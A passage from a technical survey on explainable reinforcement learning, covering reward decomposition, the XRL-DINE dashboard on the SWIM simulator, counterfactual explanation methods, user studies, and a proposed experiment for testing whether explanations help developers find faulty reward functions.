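Erwig and colleagues solved this by labelling every reward with its source, using one label for lightning and one for each fruit. The agent then learned a separate action value for each label. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed the idea further and proved that a version of it learns the correct values. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of channels, as in SWIM, with weights $w_c$. The action value is then the same weighted sum of the channels' action values:

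$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} w_c\, Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent takes the action with the highest total, so the explanation uses the same numbers as the decision. Some other methods build an explanation afterwards, which may not match how the agent chose.

All the channels have to predict the same future. After moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues first finds the action $a^{+}$ with the highest total value in $s'$. It then moves every channel's estimate towards that channel's own reward plus the discounted value of $a^{+}$:

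$$Q_c(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+})\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. An earlier method called HRA, designed to speed up learning, instead lets each channel assume that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for that channel alone.

Juozapaitis and colleagues use a small grid with gold bars and a treasure chest to show how HRA can fail. Reaching the chest ends the game. An HRA agent standing directly below the chest walked into a wall repeatedly until time ran out. The treasure channel's value for hitting the wall was calculated as if the agent could still fetch the treasure later, and the gold channel's value as if it could still fetch the gold. Moving up to the chest would have ended the game and given up the gold, so hitting the wall had a higher total. The mistake was visible in the separate channel values, but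 an HRA explanation can still be misleading because those values were based on two futures that the agent could not both have.

This matters because later work has continued to use HRA. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) checked that an HRA agent learned a simulated highway task about as well as an agent trained on the undivided reward. The similar score is evidence that the HRA agent drives adequately, but it does not show that each channel's values match what the agent will do.

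To explain why the agent preferred action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, the software subtracts one set of channel values from the other:

$$\Delta_c = w_c\,Q_c(s,a_1) - w_c\,Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive $\Delta_c$ is a reason for the choice and a negative one is a reason against it. When there are many channels, a developer may want only the reasons that matter. Let $d$ be the sum of all the disadvantages, with their minus signs removed. The minimal sufficient explanation is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them:

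$$\text{MSX}^{+} = \text{the smallest set } M \text{ with } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

The software finds this set by adding up the advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds $d$. Juozapaitis and colleagues add a second set, made up of the fewest disadvantages needed to make every advantage in the first set necessary.

In the fruit example, moving right had disadvantages of 0.20 compared with moving up, and three fruits with a combined advantage of 0.22 were enough to outweigh them. Compared with moving left, one fruit with an advantage of 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of 0.12. Erwig and colleagues found that one channel was enough in the vast majority of comparisons. Having fewer channels to look at helps only a little for SWIM, which has three, but is useful for a reward with ten or more.

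### A worked example

Suppose an agent running a SWIM site can choose from three actions. The table gives invented channel values, with the weights already included. The figures in brackets are relative values, calculated by subtracting the lowest value in each row.

| Channel | No Adaptation | Add Server | Remove Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 20 (3) | 19 (2) | 17 (0) |
| Revenue | 6 (1) | 7.5 (2.5) | 5 (0) |
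| Costs | −12 (1.5) | −13.5 (0) | −11 (2.5) |
| Total | 14 (5.5) | 13 (4.5) | 11 (2.5) |

The agent chooses No Adaptation. Satisfaction has by far the largest values, but most of each value is the same whatever the agent does. The relative values leave out this common part and keep the gaps between the totals unchanged.

No Adaptation beats Add Server by 1 on satisfaction and 1.5 on costs, and loses by 1.5 on revenue. The cost advantage alone would only cancel the revenue disadvantage, so the minimal sufficient explanation contains both costs and satisfaction. Against Remove Server, the advantage of 3 on satisfaction is a sufficient explanation by itself, because the only disadvantage is 1 on costs.

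Without the cost channel, the totals would be 26, 26.5 and 22, and Add Server would win. To find out how much the cost weight would have to change, multiply the cost channel by a factor $k$. Add Server has the higher total if

$$26.5 - 13.5k > 26 - 12k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

So the choice flips if the cost channel is scaled below one third. A developer who thinks the agent should have added a server can now suspect that the reward makes servers too expensive. However, multiplying the revenue channel by more than about 1.67 would also flip the choice. The developer can't determine from the table which weight is wrong, because that depends on what a server really costs and what a recommendation really earns.

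The table also doesn't predict what the agent would do after retraining. Each value assumes that the agent keeps its current policy, under which it might soon remove the server it has just added. If servers became cheaper, a retrained agent might keep the new one for longer, which would change the cost, revenue and satisfaction values. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the method's limits. If the estimates are accurate, the flip does prove that the current policy would no longer be the best one, because the agent could improve on it by adding a server here and then continuing as before. But the best policy under the new weight might act earlier and not need another server at this point.

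### Faults that the channels have exposed

Researchers have found surprises this way, mostly in simple simulations. In Lunar Lander, an agent has to land a spacecraft gently on a pad. It receives a reward of 100 for a safe landing and −100 for a crash, loses reward for using fuel, and earns shaping rewards for staying upright, slowing down and getting closer to the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent that landed safely, then examined its channels and found that the shaping rewards determined almost all of its choices. Even close to the ground, the penalty for crashing had hardly any effect.

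MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar pattern using a measure they call influence, which estimates how much the agent's preferred action would change if one channel were removed. A channel with a large value has little influence if that value is nearly the same for every action. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training, which the researchers took as a possible sign that the agent relied too heavily on these rewards.

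Potential-based shaping should not affect which action the agent chooses, because it changes every action's value in a given state by the same amount. A channel containing only this kind of shaping would therefore have relative values of zero. If a shaping channel often determines the agent's choice, either the shaping is not potential-based or the agent has not learned the channel's values accurately.

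Some checks can be made without deciding how the agent should behave. For instance, a channel that contains only penalties can't have a positive value. Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive values in such channels of an HRA agent. They traced these to the optimisation algorithm, which had produced small positive values early in training and amplified them in later updates. In SWIM, the same check would catch a missing minus sign in the cost term, because the cost channel would become positive. The check wouldn't work on an undivided action value, which can be positive or negative even when the reward is correct.

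A developer can also compare each channel's predictions with the rewards that the channel later received. MacGlashan and colleagues did this for a Lunar Lander agent and found that only its predictions of the landing reward were poor, and only near the end of an episode. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. The predictions improved when the agent was told how long the craft had been motionless, so the reward was right but the state lacked information. If the predictions are accurate and the behaviour is still bad, the reward is more likely to be at fault.

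### Choosing which decisions to explain

A live system makes more decisions than anyone can examine, and reward decomposition doesn't identify which ones to look at. Sequeira and Gervasio developed a way to find interestingness elements, which are moments that may reveal something about an agent. Their software records how often the agent visits each state, what it does there and how much it values the state. It then picks out very common and very rare states, states where the agent's choice varies a lot or hardly at all, and states that are better or worse than every state that could follow. It also looks for likely paths from a bad state to a good one.

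Sequeira and Gervasio tested the method on the video game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river to reach a lily pad. They deliberately distorted one agent's reward. The reward for reaching a lily pad was 5,000, but the penalty for dying in the river was 10,000 instead of the usual 200. In 2,000 test games this agent never died in the river, because it never tried to cross it. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and the other 2,396 by running out of moves. The reward may not be the only cause, because they also gave this agent lower starting values to discourage it from exploring.

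People who watched short clips of the agents drew different conclusions depending on which moments they saw. Sequeira and Gervasio compared viewers' guesses about where each agent spent its time with where it actually spent it, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete mismatch). For the agent that avoided the river, the mismatch was 0.03 after viewers saw clips of its worst situations and 0.60 after they saw clips of its best ones. Genuine clips can therefore mislead people if a tool shows the wrong moments.

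Interestingness elements identify moments to examine but do not explain the decisions made in them, which is the opposite of reward decomposition's weakness. Feit, Metzger and Pohl combined the two techniques in XRL-DINE (from "explainable reinforcement learning" and "decomposed interestingness elements"). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works, including XRL-DINE, that combine reward decomposition with another method. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* pairs the technique with HIGHLIGHTS, which selects states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected return.

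### How XRL-DINE works

XRL-DINE produces three kinds of element. The first marks decisions that go against a strong preference in one of the channels. It adapts a measure that Sequeira and Gervasio use for how varied an agent's choices are in a given state:

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions and $p_i$ is the share of visits on which the agent takes action $i$. The result is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 if it takes all actions equally often. With SWIM's five actions, an agent that takes one action on 90% of visits and a second action on the rest has a value of 0.20.

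This measure is little use for an agent that always takes the action with the highest value. Once learning has settled, such an agent makes the same choice every time, even if the second-best action is almost as good. Feit and colleagues therefore normalise each channel's action values and apply the formula to those instead of to the agent's choices. XRL-DINE marks a decision if the values in at least one channel are unequal enough and that channel's best action differs from the one the agent took.

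Feit and colleagues called this element "Important Interaction" in 2022, and Metzger and colleagues called it "Uncertain Action" in the 2023 user study. The new name is easy to misread as meaning that the agent was unsure overall, when its total may favour the chosen action by a wide margin while one channel strongly favours another. In the worked example, the revenue channel favours Add Server and the cost channel favours Remove Server, so either could trigger the element.

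XRL-DINE also describes the conflict in a generated sentence, which names the goal that would favor a different action and the goal that dominated the decision. If the software treats the channel with the largest relative value for the chosen action as the dominant goal, it would name satisfaction in the worked example. But without the cost channel, the system would have chosen Add Server over No Adaptation. A developer who read only the sentence could therefore adjust the wrong weight.

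The second element, "Reward Channel Extremum", marks local highs and lows. The value of a state is the value of the best action in it. A state is a local low if every state that could come next is better, and a local high if every one is worse. XRL-DINE can make this comparison for the agent as a whole or for a single channel. The comparison requires predicting the next state for each possible action, which the agent itself never does, so XRL-DINE trains a second neural network to do it, using the agent's stored experience. An error in that network can produce a false high or low.

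The third element, "Reward Channel Dominance", is a bar chart of how much each channel contributes to every action. One version shows the actual values, and the other shows relative values calculated as in the worked example. Feit and colleagues provide both because subtracting the lowest value discards some information.

Two thresholds control how much a developer sees. The first, $\rho$ (default 0.3), sets how unequal a channel's values must be before XRL-DINE marks a conflict. The second, $\phi$ (default 0.1), sets how far a high or low must stand out from the neighbouring states. Developers can adjust both while the system runs, for example to see more detail after a complaint. In a test over 62,000 steps, changing $\rho$ varied the share of marked decisions from almost none to all. The test did not measure whether the marked decisions were the ones a developer most needed to see.

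The dashboard arranges all this along a timeline. The top part plots the state, such as traffic and response time, on a common scale. The part below shows each channel's rewards with their highs and lows, the agent's actions, and any alternatives a channel favoured, coloured by channel. Clicking on a step opens the bar charts for that decision.

### The SWIM trace after step 22,575

Feit and colleagues demonstrated XRL-DINE on a short stretch of a SWIM run, starting at step 22,575, just after the agent's behaviour had first settled. They renumbered that step as 1. The site had ten servers and a dimmer value of 0.1, so it was already showing recommendations on only a tenth of requests.

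Traffic rose briefly at step 2, then rose again between steps 4 and 6 and stayed high. By step 5 the agent had shut down two servers, which reduced satisfaction. It lowered the dimmer at steps 4 and 6, and by step 7 the site showed no recommendations. Satisfaction recovered and running costs were lower, but revenue fell. The agent did not change the configuration from step 7 to step 13.

Throughout steps 2 to 13, the revenue channel favoured adding a server, while the cost channel repeatedly favoured removing one in the second half of the trace. The agent added a server only after step 13, and the bar chart for that step shows why it had waited. Satisfaction contributed most to No Adaptation, but Add Server was a close second, and No Adaptation stayed ahead only because of the small contribution from running costs. Remove Server had less than half the relative total of No Adaptation.

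SWIM's revenue formula contains the dimmer but not the number of servers, yet the revenue channel favoured adding servers. Metzger and colleagues explain that more servers would reduce the load on each one, so the agent could raise the dimmer again without slowing the site. Raising the dimmer immediately would increase revenue sooner, but the channel predicts revenue under the agent's whole policy, and the agent would probably soon lower the dimmer again to protect satisfaction. The action with the highest predicted revenue is therefore not necessarily the one that an agent rewarded only for revenue would choose.

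A developer could use the trace to question the weights. Feit and colleagues describe three reasonable responses to the rise in traffic: pay for more servers, stop showing recommendations, or do nothing and accept slower pages. The agent stopped showing recommendations. A developer who would rather pay for servers can see that this was the agent's second choice and that running costs were the deciding factor. An obvious next step would be to lower the weight on costs or raise the one on revenue, then retrain the agent and see what it does.

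Feit and colleagues were demonstrating a possible use of XRL-DINE and did not confirm an error in the reward. They did not retrain the agent with different weights, and no site owner judged its decisions. The behaviour is still arguably a fault. The utility function on which they based their reward ranks recommendations above saving servers, as long as the site is fast enough. The agent did the reverse when it gave up the last recommendations while running two fewer servers than before. If ten servers could have shown some recommendations within the time limit, the strict ranking would have placed that option higher.

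### What the channels cannot show

The explanations depend on how someone divided the reward. Feit and colleagues warn that channels are hard to interpret if they depend directly on one another or have no clear boundary between them. SWIM has this problem because its penalty for changing the configuration is part of all three channels. The penalty may take as much as 0.7 off the total for Add Server, which loses by only 1 in the worked example, so it could account for most of the gap. The chart would still attribute the penalty to satisfaction, revenue and costs. Putting the penalty in a fourth channel would show it separately.

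Many reward functions are not divided into named parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns several named parts instead of one number. A developer can check that the parts still add up to the original reward, but a correct sum does not guarantee that the names are right or that each part represents a single goal.

Delayed effects, such as the time a new server takes to boot, make the charts harder to interpret. A low value for Add Server could mean that the server would not help much, or that it would help a lot but too late to count for much after discounting. Metzger and colleagues suggest adding RUDDER, a technique that assigns a delayed reward to the earlier actions that caused it, but they have not tried this with XRL-DINE.

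XRL-DINE also works only with agents that learn action values. Metzger and colleagues note that policy-based algorithms, which learn the probability of each action directly, adapt more naturally when the service changes. For example, replacing the physical machines with slower ones would alter the effect of adding a server. An agent that learns action values might have to start experimenting more to discover this.

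MacGlashan and colleagues narrowed this gap by extending reward decomposition to actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy and action values together. Their first version performed worse than the same algorithm without decomposition, because learning many values is harder than learning one. With two corrections, it performed as well or slightly better. The explanations are weaker for algorithms that improve a policy using the returns it actually earned, because the predicted values then have less influence on the agent's choices.

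A channel shows which kind of reward led to a decision, but not what the agent had observed. For example, the chart might show that satisfaction favoured No Adaptation, but not whether the agent was responding to traffic, response time or the number of servers. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tries to add this information by identifying a small number of separate causes in the state that account for the channels' values.

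The most serious limit on using channels to find a misspecified reward is that they only divide up the reward someone wrote. If SWIM's reward has no term for failed requests, no channel will cover them, however finely the reward is split. The revenue channel also includes the same imaginary income from unanswered requests as the revenue term, so a developer has to look at actual sales to see that the figure is wrong.

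An error that affects every channel can be just as hard to see. All three use the same discount factor, and if it is too low, they all undervalue benefits that come after a server has booted. The bars still add up, and none looks wrong.

Errors like these may also escape XRL-DINE's conflict markers, which appear only when a channel favours a different action from the agent's. Suppose a site is overloaded and the monitoring software records its missing latency as zero. Satisfaction and revenue both look healthy, and the site saves money by running few servers. None of the three channels would give a reason to add servers, so XRL-DINE would have no conflict over servers to mark.

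## How well explanations expose reward errors

Even when a channel reveals an error, an engineer has to notice it and work out what it means. Few researchers have tested whether people can do this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

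### The XRL-DINE user study

Metzger and colleagues tested XRL-DINE on 54 software engineers in early 2023, using an online questionnaire. Of the participants, 82 per cent were students or researchers and 11 per cent worked in industry. Participants first read a description of SWIM that listed the agent's goals, its possible actions and their typical effects. They then used the dashboard to examine 21 steps of the agent's behaviour and answered eight multiple-choice questions.

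Participants answered questions about how the system had reached its current state, why the agent had preferred one action to another, and which goals its decisions served. On average, they answered 76 per cent correctly, against 21 per cent for random guessing, and a third of them got everything right. They did worst on two questions about the agent's reasons for a decision (61 and 63 per cent correct), which are the closest to what a developer has to work out when debugging a reward.

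Most ratings of the tool were positive. For usefulness, 64 per cent were positive and 15 per cent negative, and for ease of use, 53 per cent were positive and 28 per cent negative. Almost a third of participants found the dashboard hard to learn. Only 22 of the 54 participants correctly answered all the control questions about the introductory text. Those 22 scored 82 per cent on the eight tasks, so people who know their system well might do better than the average participant did.

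Most participants in the study could read the dashboard. The study did not test whether they could use it to find a wrong reward, because Metzger and colleagues did not plant an error in the reward function. They also withheld the function from participants, since its weights would have revealed some of the answers about the agent's goals. That is reasonable in a test of the dashboard, but a developer debugging a reward can read the code and has to compare it with the intended objective. The study also used a single system with three reward channels, and the chart may not be readable with ten.

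### The missing comparison group

All participants in the study answered the questions with XRL-DINE. Metzger and colleagues decided against a comparison group because people without XRL-DINE would have had "no realistic chance" of solving the tasks except by guessing. They thought the results would have reflected only the unfairness of the comparison.

This argument works for questions about what a particular channel favoured, because that information appears nowhere else. But a correct answer to one of those questions shows only that the participant found the information on the screen. The argument is weaker for the other questions. An engineer could work out from a plain log of the agent's actions why a site has eight servers, and someone who has just read that removing servers saves money could guess which goal a removal serves. People without the dashboard would therefore probably have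 scored more than 21 per cent, and nobody knows how much of the 76 per cent is due to XRL-DINE.

A fair test of whether XRL-DINE helps expose reward errors could compare it with what developers can do without its dashboard, which is to read the reward code and the log and compare the returns of two trajectories. Other studies have included groups without explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none, to compare how well the two groups recognised the causes of an agent's failures.

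Metzger and colleagues suggest that a later study could compare the parts of XRL-DINE with each other, or compare the whole tool with the two techniques it combines. Such a study would show which parts help, but not whether the tool is better than ordinary debugging.

### Repairing a game-playing agent

In an earlier study, people used explanations to repair an agent as well as to understand it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, worked with an agent that plays a clone of the video game Super Mario Bros. The agent had learned on the game's original first level, and the researchers built a new level where it failed in three places:

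- It ran into enemies when there were coins above it.
- It tried to jump on enemies under a low platform, hit the platform and died.
- It jumped in circles forever when it met an enemy trapped between a pipe and a platform.

Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning tried to fix these bugs. They could pause the game, go back to an earlier frame and ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. The program answered with a template sentence that named the two most relevant features of the situation, how safe the action was and which goal the agent was pursuing. To identify the goal, the program simulated the next two seconds and picked the part of the reward with the largest total.

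Participants made a repair by editing this sentence to specify the features that should matter, a better action and the goal that action should serve. The agent then practised in a small environment where only that goal earned reward. Within about 5 to 30 seconds, the program had a new policy for all states that matched the description.

Twelve of the 13 participants got the agent through the level, and they spent an average of about 25 minutes on the three bugs. Eight made every change they wanted. The study had no group without explanations, so being able to pause the game and retrain the agent might have been enough for them to succeed.

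Arzate Cruz and Igarashi then looked for the causes of the bugs by trying to remove them with reward shaping alone. They trained eight new agents, each of which took three to seven hours. Two still had all three bugs, and the other six had only the first. The researchers therefore believe that an inexact transition model (the agent's learned estimate of what each action leads to) caused the first bug, and that a misspecified reward caused the other two.

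This is weak evidence about the cause. Shaping can help an agent learn from a correct reward, so a bug that disappears after shaping may have been a learning failure. The new level also contained situations the agent had never met in training, and these could have caused the same behaviour under a correct reward. Comparing returns would have been a better test. If jumping in circles earned less under the original reward than getting past the enemy, that reward did not cause the bug. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say that they need a better way to identify what causes a bug.

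Whatever the cause, the participants changed the policy and left the reward function as it was. In a system that keeps learning from a wrong reward, later updates would probably undo such repairs.

### Counterfactual explanations and EARL

The "why not" answers in the Mario study included a simple counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to change for the agent to choose another action. Gajcin and colleagues, who trained the bike-sharing agent, built a Python library called EARL that offers four methods for producing such explanations. Each method searches for a state similar to the current one in which the agent would act differently.

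One method, GANterfactual-RL, trains a neural network on recorded states to turn a state into one where the agent takes another action. The other three are variants of a method called RACCER, which looks only at states the agent could actually reach:

- RACCER-HTS builds a tree of possible action sequences from the current state.
- RACCER-Advance also starts from the current state, but uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising sequences and keeps the best.
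- RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and changes the actions that led to the current state.

The first two therefore show what could happen next to change the agent's decision, and RACCER-Rewind shows what would have had to happen earlier.

All three variants favour counterfactual states that are only a few actions away, that the agent's own policy is likely to lead to, and that it would reach reliably despite chance events. To measure reliability, the original method in *RACCER* (2023) runs the same sequence of actions $A$ from state $x$ many times. It then calculates how often the agent ends up in a state where it would choose the alternative action $a'$:

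$$S(x,A,a') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(x'_i)=a'\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $x'_i$ is the state reached in run $i$.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the four methods on 100 of the 306 states their bike-sharing agent had encountered. They chose states where the best action was much better than the worst.

| Method | States explained | Plausible explanations | Features changed | Time per explanation |
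|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 99% | 82% | 69% | Under 1 millisecond |
| RACCER-HTS | 99% | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 99% | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 99% | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

An explanation counted as plausible if it broke none of three rules, one of which was that a station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity. GANterfactual-RL needs more than half a day of training before it is fast. Each state in this simulation has 38 features, so even RACCER-HTS changed about 12 of them on average. That many changes are a lot to take in for someone trying to understand why the agent moved bikes.

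These figures describe the explanations, not how people use them. Nobody used EARL to look for a faulty reward, and Gajcin and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

A counterfactual state also shows where the policy changes, but not which part of the reward makes it change. For example, the SWIM agent switches recommendations on at 100 requests per step because its reward counts revenue from unanswered requests. A counterfactual explanation might show that it would have left them off at 70 requests. This should surprise an engineer, who would expect an agent to switch recommendations off as traffic grows. But the explanation doesn't identify the revenue term, or even the reward, as the cause.

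The user study in *RACCER* found a similar gap between predicting an agent's actions and recognising its goal. It compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL in a small grid game, using the answers of 121 people who had passed attention checks. Those who saw RACCER's explanations predicted the agents' actions correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the other group. The researchers had trained two agents on different rewards, so that one avoided costly actions and the other finished as quickly as possible. When participants had to choose the right agent for someone who wanted low cost or speed, the RACCER group was right 53 per cent of the time and the other group 59 per cent. This difference was not statistically significant, and guessing would have given 50 per cent.

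### Recognising what an agent was rewarded for

A developer who can't tell what an agent's reward encourages is unlikely to notice that the reward is wrong. To test this ability, several research groups have trained agents on different rewards in the same game and asked people to tell the agents apart. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such tests, including some with goals that seem irrational to people.

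Towers and colleagues did this with the game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained one agent to eat dots and another to eat energy pills and ghosts. A third received 0.5 for every step it stayed alive, and a fourth lost 0.5 for every step it stayed alive, so its best policy was to die quickly. The fourth reward is the third with its sign reversed, which is the same kind of mistake as forgetting the minus sign in SWIM's cost term.

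The study's 100 participants, recruited online, saw a series of game situations, each with an explanation of one agent's behaviour. They chose the agent's goal from the four possibilities and rated how well they had understood each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
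| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants would have been right 25 per cent of the time by guessing, and only the videos helped them do clearly better than that for every goal. With the reward forecasts, they recognised the agent with the reversed reward about half the time, because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three agents, the forecasts were little better than guessing. With the screen maps, participants most often answered that the agent trying to die was eating dots.

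These participants were not engineers, and some said the survey had confused them. But the right answer was always on a list of four, an advantage that a developer looking for an unknown error in a reward lacks. Towers and colleagues also had no group that saw the game without explanations, so the result for the videos may partly reflect how much people can tell from watching an agent play.

*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) trained three Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward that made it focus on edible blue ghosts, power pills or avoiding ghosts. Participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each agent. Those who saw only game situations and the agent's actions were right for an average of 0.8 of the three agents, compared with 1.65 for those who also saw GANterfactual-RL's explanations.

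Part of this gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. Each group began with 30 people, and the researchers later excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the explanations, which could only apply to people who were given them. The remaining members of the GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have been more careful on average. The explanations also did not help people choose which agent would survive longer or score more points.

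Reward decomposition, the basis of XRL-DINE, has done well in tests of this kind. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, participants judged which parts of the reward an agent prioritized. Those who saw the channel values did better than those who saw only video summaries, both on a simulated highway and in Pac-Man, but they did not rate their explanations any higher. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) describes two further studies of reward decomposition, a display of what another action would have led to, and the two together. According to *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, the combination worked better than either alone.

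These results are the best evidence that channels can help with reward errors, but the task suited the method. A chart of channel values shows almost directly which reward the agent prefers. The participants did not have to decide whether that preference was a mistake or to notice that something was missing from the reward.

### Explanations that create false confidence

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *ACTER* (2024) reports a study in which 60 people learned about car crashes caused by a simulated driving agent. All participants saw which earlier action was responsible for each crash, and one of the two groups also saw what the agent could have done instead. Participants then examined new crashes without explanations.

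The first group identified the responsible action in 43 per cent of cases and the second in 42 per cent. The first group found a way to prevent the crash in 17 per cent of cases and the second in 18.5 per cent. Neither difference was significant, but the first group reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent and rated their explanations as more useful. A developer with the same false confidence might change the wrong weight in a reward function and stop looking for the real error.

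In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants who felt very confident after reading a description of the agent's next action were right only 21 per cent of the time. Across all the explanations, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well participants felt they understood an explanation and how often they were right. The favourable ratings of XRL-DINE are therefore evidence that engineers might be willing to use it, but not that it helps them find errors.

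A poor explanation may make people less accurate. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), researchers made a Space Invaders agent faulty by hiding its own ship from it. They told 60 people that one of two agents had a malfunction and asked them to identify it, first from videos and then with explanations.

One group saw computer-generated images of situations in which the agent would have acted differently. The share who identified the faulty agent rose from 57 to 90 per cent, and 60 per cent could also say what the fault was, up from none. The other group saw the most similar real images from a collection of 25 million. Their success rate fell from 63 to 47 per cent, though with 30 people in each group, the fall could be due to chance. Yet every participant in both groups said the explanations were useful. The fault was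 in what the agent could see, not in its reward, so the 90 per cent figure does not apply to reward errors.

People may also need different tools for suspecting a fault and for confirming it. *ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a driving agent that behaved normally until a certain event, after which it kept to the top lane or tried to hit other cars. Thirteen people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning tried to identify the event that triggered the change. Five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and eight used ASQ-IT, which lets users search for clips of particular behaviour. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a later account of the study, reports that four of the HIGHLIGHTS users guessed the trigger after two videos, compared with two of the ASQ-IT users.

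ASQ-IT users who guessed correctly could then verify their answer, but one HIGHLIGHTS user complained that even 100 videos would not help without a way to refute a guess. The groups are tiny, but a developer using XRL-DINE might well have the same complaint. Its dashboard shows decisions the agent has already made, so a developer who suspects a weight is wrong has to test that another way, such as by comparing returns or retraining the agent.

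### A decisive experiment

None of these studies gave developers a hand-written reward with a planted error and measured how often they found it with and without explanations. The closest plan is EvalXRL, a benchmark proposed in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. The researchers had not yet run it when they published the proposal in August 2026. In their plan, a coding agent based on a language model receives a broken reinforcement learning agent, its source code and one explanation method, and tries to repair the fault. Several of the planned faults are reward errors, such as the shrunken reward for large treasures in Treasure Grid. The score measures how much of the lost performance the repair restores:

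$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}}-P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{broken}}}$$

$P_{\text{broken}}$ is the performance of the faulty agent, $P_{\text{post}}$ its performance after the repair, and $P_{\text{clean}}$ that of an agent that never had the fault. The main score is limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the faulty agent scores 40, the fault-free one 90 and the repaired one 70, the repair score is 0.6. If a coding agent without any explanation method reaches 0.5 on the same fault, the explanations add only 0.1. Performance is measured in a separate copy of the environment that the coding agent can't change. This is essential for reward errors because an agent can score well on a faulty reward while behaving badly.

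EvalXRL also includes a coding agent that is told what the fault is. If even that agent often fails to repair it, the difficulty lies in the repair rather than the diagnosis. The researchers expect at least one explanation method to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is unrelated to the cause. They also warn that a language model reads explanations differently from a person, and suggest a follow-up with about 12 people who know software engineering.

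An experiment using SWIM could test whether explanations help human developers. Every participant would get the reward code, a log of the agent's behaviour, a tool for comparing returns and a written description of what the site's owner wants. A randomly chosen half would also get XRL-DINE. Some agents would have a wrong reward, while others would have a correct one but behave badly because they had too little training or the site had changed. Participants would say whether the reward was at fault, which part was wrong and how sure they were.

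The agents with correct rewards are needed because an explanation might simply make people more suspicious. A suitable measure is therefore

$$J = P(\text{blames reward} \mid \text{reward wrong}) - P(\text{blames reward} \mid \text{reward correct})$$

If XRL-DINE raised the first probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the second from 0.1 to 0.4, $J$ would stay at 0.4. Developers would find more reward errors but also change more correct rewards.

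The planted errors should include some that the channels ought to reveal, such as a missing minus sign in the cost term, and some that they can't, such as a missing term for failed requests. If participants with XRL-DINE overlooked the missing term more often than participants without it, normal-looking charts might have reassured them. A third group could receive charts from a different agent, to check whether any benefit comes from the content of the explanations or from spending more time on the problem.

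Participants would then correct the reward and retrain the agent, and the experimenters would judge the result by the owner's objective. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study with a similar measure. A robot arm either names the feature of its task that it is unsure about or only shows what it has learned, and then asks a person for demonstrations. The researchers measure how well the robot chooses movements using the reward learned from those demonstrations. This reward is learned rather than hand-written, but the measure has the same advantage of depending on the resulting behaviour rather than on whether people liked the explanation.

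Such an experiment would need more people than most of the studies so far. Suppose half the developers find a planted error without XRL-DINE and 70 per cent find it with the tool. If each person examines one agent, about 90 people per group are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With the 54 participants of the XRL-DINE study split into two equal groups, the difference would have to be about 34 percentage points for the same chance of detection. Fewer people would be needed if each examined several agents, though they might get better at finding errors with practice.

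## Checking a reward function before training on it

A developer can find many errors in a reward function before training an agent on it. The function is a formula, so the developer can use it to score any behaviour, including behaviour that has never happened. The developer needs only some example trajectories and an opinion about which are better, to compare with the scores. Explaining an agent's decisions is possible only after the agent has learned to make them, and in a live service, users have by then been affected by whatever it learned.

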